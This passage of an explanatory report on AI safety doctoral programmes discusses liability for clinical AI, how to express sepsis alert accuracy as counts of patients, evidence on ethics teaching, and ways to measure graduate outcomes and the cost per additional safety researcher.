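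They could also sue the manufacturer. Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987 they would have to show that the product was defective, but not that the company was careless. Software supplied without hardware may not count as a product. The court would judge the product as it was at the time of supply, which would weaken their claim if a later update caused the death. The company could also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time.

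Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* that a doctor who uses AI is the easiest person to sue, because a claim against her needs less evidence and her employer can afford to pay. They compare her to the driver of a car that is steering itself. In many Tesla collisions, the Autopilot system gave up control less than a second before the impact, but a British court would probably still hold the driver liable.

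Burton and colleagues worry that the victim will bear the loss, while Lawton and colleagues worry that the doctor will. Either can happen, depending on whether the court thinks the doctor should have spotted the mistake. A good exercise is to have students argue both sides of a case involving a patient's death. Ibrahim Habli of the University of York co-wrote *Mind the Gaps* and the papers on sepsis, Dora and liability sinks, so students should also read lawyers from outside this group.

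Burton and colleagues want Parliament to treat a machine like an employee for liability purposes. A hospital would then have to compensate patients for a machine's mistake whenever it would have to for the same mistake by a member of staff. They argue that the law should not reward a hospital for choosing the more dangerous option. Suppose staff errors in one task cost a hospital £100,000 a year in compensation. If software does twice as much harm but its victims can't sue, the hospital saves £100,000 a year by using it, while patients are left with £200,000 of uncompensated harm.

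This proposal leaves open how good the software has to be. Lawton and colleagues ask whether a court should compare it with a reasonable doctor or with other reasonable software. A company that argues for the lower standard would be admitting that its product is worse than a doctor, which would make it hard to sell.

The software's design can change who seems responsible. The software could predict the effects of several doses and let the doctor choose, instead of recommending one. Lawton and colleagues expect doctors to accept liability more readily for decisions they understand. A lawyer who joins the team early can suggest this design, but once the hospital has bought the product, she can do little more than rewrite the warnings.

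Doctors may also learn to protect themselves by agreeing with AI. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, an experiment with 2,000 American adults, found that people judged a doctor less liable if she had accepted the AI's advice. A doctor who knows this might follow advice to give more fluid to a patient who already has too much. But the experiment measured the opinions of potential jurors, and in England a judge normally decides such claims without a jury. Evidence from practice is scarce. *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In*, a review of earlier research, found only three studies that mentioned malpractice, and no consensus on who should be legally responsible.

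In the European Union, students also need to know the AI Act. It sets duties for developers and users that apply before anyone is harmed, but does not itself compensate victims. The sepsis software would probably count as high-risk. Its developer would have to manage risks throughout the product's life, check the training data and tell hospitals how accurate the software is. The developer would also have to design the software so that people can overrule it and stay aware that they may trust it too much. The hospital would have to assign oversight to trained staff with enough authority.

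An EU amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, which probably include the sepsis software. Students should learn what the duties are and how to check the dates, which could move again.

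The EU has also replaced the 1985 directive behind Britain's Consumer Protection Act. The new directive treats software as a product, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to bring it into national law. A family might then win a case in Ireland that it would lose in Britain.

### What an alert means

Hospitals look for sepsis before they choose a dose, and software can help with this step too. Suppose a hospital screens 1,000 patients, of whom 2 per cent have sepsis. The software has a sensitivity of 90 per cent, which means it raises an alert for 90 per cent of the patients who have sepsis. Its specificity is 95 per cent, which means it raises no alert for 95 per cent of those who don't.

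| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 18 | 49 | 67 |
| No alert | 2 | 931 | 933 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 alerts, or about 27 per cent, are correct. A doctor who has heard that the software is "95 per cent accurate" might expect nearly all of them to be correct. After a week of false alarms, she might start ignoring the alerts.

In general, if *p* is the share of patients with sepsis, *s* the sensitivity and *c* the specificity, the share of alerts that are correct is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)). Here that is 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.049), or 0.27. On a ward where 20 per cent of patients have sepsis, the same software would raise 180 correct alerts and 40 false ones for every 1,000 patients, so 82 per cent would be correct. Because the figure depends on how common sepsis is on the ward, a hospital can't copy it from the manufacturer's brochure.

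The hospital could require stronger signs of sepsis before the software raises an alert. If this increased specificity to 99 per cent but reduced sensitivity to 70 per cent, there would be about ten false alarms instead of 49, and 58 per cent of alerts would be right. But the software would miss six patients with sepsis instead of two. A communicator can explain this choice to the hospital's managers and patients, but she should not make it for them by mentioning only the false alarms.

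Experiments support using counts of people instead of percentages. In *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995) gave students problems like this one. The students reasoned correctly in 16 per cent of cases with percentages and 46 per cent with counts. McDowell and Jacobs (2017) pooled 35 studies in *Meta-Analysis of the Effect of Natural Frequencies on Bayesian Reasoning* and found a similar advantage but lower scores, 4 per cent with percentages and 24 per cent with counts.

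Counts help, but most people still get the answer wrong, so the hospital should do the sum itself and print the result. An alert could read: "Possible sepsis. About 27 in every 100 alerts on this ward are correct. Examine the patient now." The instruction matters as much as the figure, because a doctor who reads only the figure might decide to wait.

The figures are uncertain because they come from a limited number of patients. Kaas and colleagues report that Dora had a sensitivity of 94 per cent in a study of cataract patients, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 85 to 98. At that sensitivity, Dora would miss about six of every 100 patients whom a specialist would want to see again. The true number could plausibly be anywhere from two to 15, and a manager planning a service needs to know that it could be as high as 15.

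Some developers may fear that admitting uncertainty will make people trust them less. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers*. Giving a numerical range reduced trust only slightly, while saying in words that a number was uncertain reduced it more. The participants were members of the public reading about subjects such as unemployment, so doctors treating patients might react differently.

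Students should test their wording. They could show an alert to ten nurses who have never seen it, ask them how many out of 100 patients who trigger it have sepsis and what they would do next, then rewrite the alert if the answers are wrong. Students will also need different versions for different readers. A hospital manager wants to know how many staff hours the false alarms will take, while a regulator wants to know which patients were in the test.

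### Whether ethics teaching changes conduct

The most relevant evidence is a survey of more than 500 working engineers in the United States. *Learning to prioritize the public good* (Cech and Finelli, 2024) found that engineers who had learned about their duties to the public in engineering classes were more likely to have noticed ethical issues at work and to have acted on a concern. Nearly a third of those surveyed said they had never received such training. *Are tomorrow's engineers ready to face AI's ethical challenges?* (Goldenkoff and Cech) reports that trained engineers were 30 per cent more likely to have noticed an issue and 52 per cent more likely to have taken action.

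A student of risk communication should ask what baseline these percentages refer to. If ten in every 100 untrained engineers had taken action, 52 per cent more would be about 15 in every 100.

The survey also can't show that the classes caused the difference. People who already care about public safety may choose such classes, or remember them better 20 years later. The engineers described their own conduct, and may have done so too favorably. Those who noticed more problems may simply work for worse companies.

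Training at work and through professional societies made comparatively little difference. This counts against the idea that conscientious people just remember their training better, because they should remember this training too. It does not rule the idea out, though, since an employer may put everyone through the same online course, whether they care or not.

Cech, Finelli and colleagues (2022), in *Does Public Welfare Responsibility Training in Engineering Education Shape...*, gave 120 engineers one of four ethical dilemmas at random. Those who had received training felt better prepared and were less uncomfortable about reporting the problem. However, the study did not randomly assign who received training, so it has the same weakness as the larger survey.

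Engineering degrees may work against ethics teaching. Cech (2014), in *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?*, surveyed students at four colleges throughout their studies and argued that their interest in public welfare may decline. Researchers on a later project, which the US National Science Foundation lists with *Learning to prioritize the public good*, interviewed 62 master's students in electrical and computer engineering. Most felt unprepared for the ethical problems of AI, and students said their courses often left ethics out or treated it as a "soft skill".

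A stronger test comes from outside engineering. For *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020), Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer assigned 1,332 students to discuss the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity, then checked receipts from campus restaurants. The share of larger purchases that included meat fell from 52 to 45 per cent among students who had discussed meat, and stayed at 52 per cent in the other group.

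This experiment measured students' behavior rather than their stated views, and it had a proper comparison group. But the receipts covered only 495 of the students, and choosing a different lunch is much easier than telling a manager that a release is unsafe. The evidence justifies some ethics teaching, but it is too weak to promise a funder that graduates will raise safety concerns.

### How much each student should learn

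Shannon Vallor and Ewa Luger argue for broader expertise in the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *A shrinking path to safety*, written before the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. They accept that governments need technical experts, but say that experts with narrow knowledge have made dangerous mistakes. Car designers tested seatbelts on dummies shaped like an average man, and women died at higher rates. Makers of pulse oximeters, which measure oxygen in the blood, did not ensure that they worked on darker skin, and during the pandemic the devices missed dangerously low oxygen levels.

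These examples show that designers overlooked many of the people they were supposed to protect, but not that a philosopher would have noticed. A safety engineer who insisted on testing the oximeter on patients of every skin colour would have found the fault without any training in ethics. Vallor and Luger also lead a research programme that connects the humanities with AI, so they have a stake in the conclusion.

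Vallor and Luger's argument is stronger where more testing would not help. The summit's organisers wanted to keep advanced AI in line with "our values and intentions", and Vallor and Luger ask whose values these are. The sepsis software raises the same problem on a smaller scale, because data cannot establish how many missed cases a hospital should accept in return for fewer false alarms.

The main objection to breadth is that students will learn many subjects but none of them well. A computer scientist who has attended six lectures on liability may be more dangerous than one who has attended none, if she now thinks she doesn't need a lawyer. Teams can also treat ethics as a form to fill in, copying the table of benefits and risks from their last project and changing the product's name without talking to users such as nurses.

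Time is another problem. Forty hours each of ethics, law, risk communication, psychology and economics would come to 200 hours, more than five weeks of full-time work. Students would have to fit this in alongside machine learning, hazard analysis and a thesis. If a programme accepts every request from employers and academics, it will need people with the skills of an engineer, a lawyer and a counsellor. Few people have all these skills, and a university can't teach them all in four years.

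A team should cover all these fields, and each member should know enough about the fields outside their own to ask for help. The table suggests how much that is.

| Field | What every student should be able to do | What to leave to a specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | List who could suffer harm and who had no say | Defend a principle against people who reject it |
| Law | Recognise who might be liable and keep the records a court would need | Negotiate the contract between the hospital and the developer |
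| Risk communication | Turn percentages into counts of people | Design an experiment on how nurses read an alert |

A programme could teach the ethics, law and risk communication in this table in about 12 hours each, roughly a week in total. The time would be better spent on one case than on three separate sets of lectures. Students could follow the sepsis software from its specification to a mock trial. The lawyers could explain negligence to the engineers and learn from them why nobody can say exactly how the model produced a dose.

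Teachers can work in teams too. The University of Michigan College of Engineering's *Educating people-first engineers* (2024) describes a teaching partnership between Cynthia Finelli, an engineer, and Erin Cech, a sociologist. When an engineer teaches part of the ethics course, students have less reason to treat it as an interruption to their real work.

Teams fail when the specialists join too late. Burton and colleagues want lawyers and ethicists to help define where a system will operate, judge difficult cases during design and investigate accidents. A doctoral programme can practise this by letting the philosopher and the lawyer send a design back. If the programme has no lawyer that year, it could ask the hospital's solicitor to join the team for a few afternoons, which would cost far less than appointing a lecturer.

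## How to judge whether a programme works

A doctoral programme can teach its students well and still add nobody to AI safety, because they may take other jobs afterwards or may have been heading for the field anyway. Universities can easily count the places they fill and the degrees they award, but these figures are not enough to judge a programme. Publications, influence on standards and graduates' jobs are better evidence. The best measure is the number of people working in safety who would not be there without the programme, but it is also the hardest to obtain.

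### Places and completion

A programme that fills its places offers something students want. The US National Science Foundation's research traineeships (NRT) have trained more than 5,000 people at 118 institutions, according to NSF's *Celebrating 10 years of NRT*. But this count can't show whether the trainees now do anything they would not have done otherwise.

A university can fill a new centre without training any more people. If a department already pays for 12 students a year to work on robot safety, it could move them into the centre and spend the money it saves on something else. A funder should ask how many doctoral students the department had in the subject before the grant, and how many good applicants the centre turned away.

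Completion is a stricter test, though universities have some freedom in how they count it. WISE CDT's *Completion Rates* covers a UK doctoral centre in water research up to December 2024. Of the 84 students it had recruited, 58 had earned a PhD, one had earned an MPhil (a lower research degree), six were still writing and 19 had withdrawn. The centre projects a completion rate of 77.4 per cent, which counts the MPhil and assumes that all six will finish. The rate for PhDs alone will be between 69 and 76 per cent. The centre points out that the pandemic delayed its students, and that the usual UK rate before then was about 75 to 80 per cent.

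Some students who leave a programme still work in its field. Fifteen of the 19 left for jobs, and WISE CDT knows of many who work in water, environment or energy. One leads digital work on water at the engineering firm Arup, and Bangor University has named a laboratory after him for helping to develop ways of tracking disease through sewage. A safety programme's completion rate would be higher if a student finished and went to work on advertising software than if she left in her third year to join a regulator.

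In the Safer Autonomous Systems (SAS) network, 12 of the 15 original researchers (80 per cent) kept their posts to the end. This is not a doctoral completion rate, because the posts lasted three years and a European doctorate often takes longer. The final report on CORDIS describes the researchers' work but does not include the number who earned a degree.

### Publications and standards

If a paper is published, at least a few reviewers found it convincing. The SAS researchers' work included a way of combining sensor data, which they tried on a real ship, and a safety case for a chatbot that talks to patients. According to CORDIS, the network's papers "clearly had a large impact", but this is the network's own account. It would be better evidence if a shipbuilder had adopted the sensor method.

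Counting papers rewards students who split one result into four papers, and co-authorship makes it hard to tell what the student did. Interdisciplinary papers also tend to collect citations late, so a funder who counts citations two years after graduation will underrate the programme.

A change to a safety standard can matter more than a paper, because every manufacturer that follows the standard has to act on it. SAS's members and partners worked on several standards, including ISO 26262 for cars, ISO 21448 on the safety of the intended function, and UL 4600 for autonomous products. CORDIS credits this work to the organisations, not the 15 researchers, and companies such as Bosch and Jaguar Land Rover would probably have sent engineers to the standards committees without SAS.

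A funder could ask each graduate to name a clause in a standard that she drafted or changed, then ask the committee's chair how the clause would have read without her. Most graduates will have nothing to report because standards take years to write, so this method is better for finding a few large successes than for calculating an average.

### Where graduates go

SAS ended in 2023, and the first students at the Safe and Trusted AI centre in London were due to finish that year. Neither programme appears to have published figures on where its graduates work, though both could do so quickly. CORDIS lists all 18 people who held the SAS posts, and a research assistant could probably trace most of them in a couple of days.

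Even published destination figures need careful reading. AI4BI CDT's *Alumni Destinations* shows that in autumn 2025, 42 per cent of graduates from an Edinburgh centre for biomedical AI were working in industry, 42 per cent in academia, 11 per cent in research organisations and 5 per cent in healthcare. The page gives no head count, but the percentages fit a group of 19 people (eight, eight, two and one), in which case the healthcare figure would represent one person.

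The categories are also too broad for a safety programme, because "industry" would include both a graduate who tests car brakes and one who makes a chatbot harder to stop using.

The UK's national survey of graduates also cannot show who works on AI safety. It collects graduates' job titles and duties 15 months after they graduate, and coders sort these into standard occupations and industries. The codes can distinguish a programmer from a lecturer, but not a programmer who tests models for dangerous abilities from one who makes them faster. Hancock and Wakeling (2025) point out in *Scoping revisions to the Graduate Outcomes survey*, a review for UKRI, that graduates with several jobs describe only their main one, and that the survey misses any job they took and left within the 15 months. Hancock and Wakeling recommend a second survey, ideally five years after graduation.

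They also want all doctoral graduates to answer the extra questions that currently go only to those with UKRI funding. These questions cover placements and work with other disciplines, so an analyst could check whether graduates who did a placement ended up in different jobs from those who did not.

A programme can ask its graduates a more useful question: "How many hours did you spend last week on work that mainly aims to prevent harm from AI?" York is well placed to do this because, according to the university, the duties of the operations director at its SAINTS centre include keeping in touch with alumni.

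SAINTS can't yet be judged by its outcomes. Its first students should finish from autumn 2028. If one of them graduates in January 2029, the national survey will reach her in about April 2030, and a five-year follow-up would reach her in 2034. But York's last funded group starts in 2028, so someone will have to decide whether to fund another group before any of these results exist. They will have to use weaker evidence, such as how many students are still enrolled and whether employers want them back after placements.

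### Comparison with people outside the programme

To estimate what a programme adds, evaluators need to know what similar people did without it. The most useful attempt at this comparison concerns IGERT, a National Science Foundation scheme that began in 1998. It gave American science and engineering students a stipend and joint interdisciplinary training in addition to their department's requirements.

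In *Bridging Disciplinary Divides*, Carney and Neishi (2010) surveyed IGERT graduates and people with doctorates from similar departments that had no IGERT programme. They chose these departments partly from a list of those that IGERT departments saw as competitors, and matched the graduates by citizenship and year of graduation.

| | IGERT graduates | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Were interested in interdisciplinary study when they applied | 85% | 75% |
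| Used at least two disciplines in their thesis | 75% | 61% |
| Average time to finish | 5.63 years | 6.04 years |
| Mainly do research in their job | 75% | 63% |
| Work on projects that combine disciplines | 84% | 73% |
| Work with people from other disciplines | 83% | 81% |
| Name interdisciplinary training or collaboration as what helped most in their job | 53% | 16% |

The two groups found jobs in similar sectors, and IGERT graduates reported less difficulty finding their first job. These results offer some reassurance that interdisciplinary training doesn't make people unemployable. They are weaker evidence that IGERT changed its students, because the IGERT group was already more interested in interdisciplinary work before it started. Carney and Neishi warn about this and call their findings exploratory. The response rates are another reason for caution, as only 52 per cent of the comparison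 group replied, against 66 per cent of the matched IGERT graduates.

The stipend may explain the shorter time to finish better than the training does. Graduates partly credited the stipend because it left them free to concentrate on their own research, and an ordinary scholarship could do the same. The average time to finish also leaves out everyone who never finished. After ten years, 54 per cent of IGERT students had completed their doctorates, compared with 55 to 64 per cent of science and engineering students at a small sample of other institutions.

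Carney and Neishi also found that 12 per cent of IGERT graduates would not have enrolled at their university without the programme. This result comes closest to measuring what the programme added, but some of them would presumably have studied the same subject elsewhere.

People who applied to the same programme and narrowly missed a place make a fairer comparison. NORC's *Employment and Professional Productivity of Graduate Research Fellowship Program Fellows (1994–2011)* (2015) compared holders of a prestigious American fellowship with applicants who received only an honourable mention. The fellows published more papers, gave more presentations and won more grants. But the judges had rated the fellows higher from the start, so some of the difference probably reflects ability.

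York could compare the careers of the students it admits with those of applicants who narrowly missed a place. Suppose 60 per cent of the admitted students end up in safety work, compared with 30 per cent of those narrowly rejected. With 12 people in each group, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference would run from about −8 to 68 percentage points, which is too wide to be useful. With 60 in each group, it would run from about 13 to 47. York would therefore learn little from one year's students but a fair amount from five years' worth, provided that it asks applicants for permission to contact them later. It would also help to ask new students what they would have done if York had rejected them, because their answers will be more reliable at 22 than at 30.

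### Reviews of UK centres

The UK has funded doctoral centres on a large scale but has never published a comparison like the IGERT one for safety, and existing reviews mostly judge training. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) opened its first centres in 2009. Its own evaluation in 2011 was positive, and it expanded the scheme to 115 centres in 2013, according to Physics World's *Dismay as cuts hit major UK PhD training programme*.

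In 2017 the council's chief executive said the centres were "setting the gold standard" for this kind of training. But Times Higher Education's *UK research council ‘misleading’ on quality of doctoral training* (2018) reported that 44 of the 115 centres had received the top rating of "good", while the council had called 19 for further interviews because their standards were less than satisfactory. UKRI had refused to release the centres' individual scores, calling the request "vexatious", until the Information Commissioner ordered it to. An academic on the panel interviewing for the next round of centres said she had not known about the reviews.

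A rating of "good", or the lack of one, does not show whether graduates entered the right jobs. But whoever decides on a centre's next grant should at least see its last review. A funder can guarantee this by stating in the original grant that it will publish the scores.

Doctoral training centres in the social sciences have been studied more independently. Researchers from Liverpool Hope and Bath Spa universities wrote on Wonkhe that most earlier studies came from academics who belonged to the centres. They interviewed 60 senior academics, research managers and doctoral students, and analysed national data on student numbers. Their report, *The DTC Effect*, acknowledges that centres could offer students research in more than one discipline and excellent training in methods, but suggests that even funded students did not necessarily identify strongly with their centre.

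The shared group is much of what a centre adds to an ordinary doctorate. A funder could check whether the group works by asking each student to name someone outside her discipline who has read one of her drafts in the past six months. If most students can't, the centre is providing little more than stipends.

UKRI appointed the consultancy SQW to design a way of evaluating its doctoral funding. SQW's *Informing an evaluation of UKRI Studentship Investments* describes this work, which includes possible comparisons with what would have happened without the funding.

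### What crossing disciplines does to a career

The evidence suggests that interdisciplinary training puts graduates at a modest disadvantage in some careers, so a programme could lose people it had spent four years preparing.

In *Interdisciplinary PhDs face barriers to top university placement within their disciplines*, Zheng, Peng and colleagues (2025) studied 32,977 people who earned doctorates between 2005 and 2018 and became tenure-track academics at American universities. They scored each person's doctoral research from 0 to 1 on the Rao-Stirling index, which rises when someone works in more fields, divides the work more evenly or chooses fields further apart. For two fields, the usual formula is 2*p*(1 − *p*)*d*, where *p* is the share of the work in one field and *d* is the distance between them. If the distance between computing and law were 0.8, a student who spent three-quarters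 of her work on computing would score 0.3, and one who divided it equally would score 0.4.

That difference of 0.1 was associated with 11.2 per cent lower odds of a job at a top 5 per cent university in physics and engineering, and 10.5 per cent lower odds in the social sciences. A 10 per cent chance would fall to about 9 per cent. Mathematics and computing were the main exception, but the disadvantage still appeared there among people with doctorates from the highest-ranked universities.

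The study covers only people who became academics at these universities, so it can't show whether interdisciplinary graduates are less likely to get an academic job at all. It suggests that the top universities hire fewer of them because existing staff there are more specialised and tend to choose people whose research resembles their own. This may be a mistake, because the interdisciplinary researchers whom these universities did hire went on to publish more than their colleagues.

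Research on how interdisciplinary doctorates affect pay is mixed. In *Boundary Spanning in Academia*, Kniffin and Hanks examined people who earned American doctorates in 2010. Those with interdisciplinary theses earned $1,700 less in their first year, after allowing for discipline, age, gender and ethnicity, according to College Insurrection's *Study Finds Combining Degree Disciplines May Lower Earning Potential* (2013). But in *Early career PhD salaries* (2014), Hanks and Kniffin found neither a gain nor a loss in most cases.

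A much larger study, *Dissertators with Distantly Related Foci Face Divergent Near-Term Outcomes* (Kniffin, Hanks and colleagues, 2020), found a lasting penalty in survey data on about 688,000 people. But it separated theses that combined neighbouring fields, such as civil and mechanical engineering, from those that combined distant ones, such as robotics and economics, and that distinction matters for a programme like York's. On a simple average, people who combined neighbouring fields earned less than specialists, while those who combined distant fields earned about as much. One likely reason is that 52 per cent of the neighbouring-field group took postdocs, which usually pay less than industry, compared with 42 per cent of the distant-field group and 41 per cent of specialists.

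Among interdisciplinary graduates, those in lower-paid fields such as the humanities tended to earn more if they combined distant subjects, while engineers tended to earn more if they stayed close to engineering. A philosopher who learns machine learning may therefore earn more, while an engineer who learns law may earn less. These salaries are from one year after the doctorate, and none of the studies is specifically about AI safety.

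Graduates who stay in research also have to win grants. Bromham, Dinnage and Hua (2016), in *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success*, used a measure from biodiversity research to calculate how widely a proposal ranged across fields. They applied it to 18,476 proposals to the Australian Research Council from 2010 to 2014, according to Nature Asia. Proposals that combined more distant fields were less likely to be funded, whatever the main subject, the year or the number of fields. Reviewers may have misjudged good proposals, or the proposals may have been weaker, since it is hard to write well for two disciplines at once.

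### Supervisors, examiners and journals

A student with two supervisors may get two sets of instructions. Suppose she is studying software that sorts ambulance calls. One supervisor, a safety engineer, wants a complete hazard analysis, while the other, a machine-learning professor, wants a new training method in time for a January conference. If each gives her a full workload, she will do both jobs badly.

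According to the UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted AI in London, each student registers at her main supervisor's university but can use the resources of both universities. This makes it clear who is responsible for her. A programme should also hold monthly meetings with both supervisors present, write down what they agree and settle in advance who decides if they disagree. York needs a rule for settling disagreements more than most programmes do, because its students have supervisors from several disciplines.

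Examiners can disagree in the same way. A lawyer might consider the legal chapter of a thesis superficial, while an engineer sees no need for it. Bammer argues in *Why are interdisciplinary research proposals less likely to be funded* that specialists may be poorly equipped to judge how a project brings disciplines together. She recommends adding people with interdisciplinary experience to grant review panels, a remedy that would also suit doctoral examinations.

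IGERT students avoided some of this risk by meeting all the normal requirements of their home department, but that meant more work. A safeguard that takes less work is for the supervisors to agree, a year before the thesis is due, which chapters have to satisfy which discipline. An outsider from each field can then read one chapter while there is still time to fix it.

An article that is half hazard analysis and half liability law suits few journals. Students usually have to write two papers, one for each audience, and a programme should allow time for this. The programme can also help them look for jobs outside their original field. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, the disadvantage fell mainly on people who applied within their original field. Those who moved to a different field suffered little or none, so a computer scientist with a thesis on liability might do well to apply to a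 law school.

The University of York says it has appointed an academic to lead on careers. Just over half of IGERT graduates said that networking through the programme had helped them get a job, and one believed they were hired because they were a programmer "fluent in biology".

### What each additional safety worker costs

Suppose a centre has 60 places, 85 per cent of its students finish, 60 per cent of those enter safety work, and half of these would not have done so otherwise. The centre would then add about 15 people to safety work (60 × 0.85 × 0.6 × 0.5). York's grant may differ from the UK average of £9.75 million, but at that average each additional person would cost about £640,000.

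The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change to the assumptions | Additional people | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | £640,000 |
| 77 per cent finish, as WISE projects | 14 | £700,000 |
| 40 per cent of graduates enter safety | 10 | £960,000 |
| 80 per cent of graduates enter safety | 20 | £480,000 |
| 12 per cent of those in safety are additional | 4 | £2.7 million |
| 90 per cent of those in safety are additional | 28 | £350,000 |
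| Each student costs UKRI £117,500 | 15 | £460,000 |
| The cost includes partners' contributions | 15 | £1.2 million |

The £117,500 is £564 million divided by about 4,800 students, both figures reported in Times Higher Education's *UKRI announces £564 million for revamped PhD studentships* (2024). The last row adds each student's equal share of the £110 million that UKRI counted from the centres' partners.

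Because the calculation multiplies the three percentages, doubling any one of them would halve the cost. The additional share matters most because it is the most uncertain. UK completion rates were about 75 to 80 per cent before the pandemic, fairly close to the 85 per cent assumed here, but nobody has measured how many safety researchers a doctorate brings into the field. The 12 per cent in the table is IGERT's figure for a different question, and the true share could be lower.

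A programme's effect also depends on the job market. If a graduate takes a post that 20 other good candidates wanted, the field may gain nobody, even if she is new to safety. If she fills a post that had been empty for a year, or supervises three people who could not otherwise have started, the field gains at least one person. The calculation leaves out the benefit of supervision, as well as students who drop out and go straight into safety work.

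Fellowships look far cheaper by the same method. MATS estimated that each extra fellow costs $40,800. If 80 per cent of fellows enter safety and half of those would not have done so otherwise, each additional person would cost about £78,000. A doctoral graduate would have to be worth about eight of these additional fellows to match that, and she might be if she spends 20 years training other researchers. The comparison also understates the cost of fellowships if most fellows were already determined to work in safety. If only 6 per cent of the fellows who enter safety were additional, the cost per additional person would be about the same as for the doctorate.

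A funder could replace the most important guess with evidence by tracing and interviewing 60 graduates and 60 applicants who narrowly missed a place. At £100 each, this would cost £12,000, or about 0.1 per cent of the average grant.
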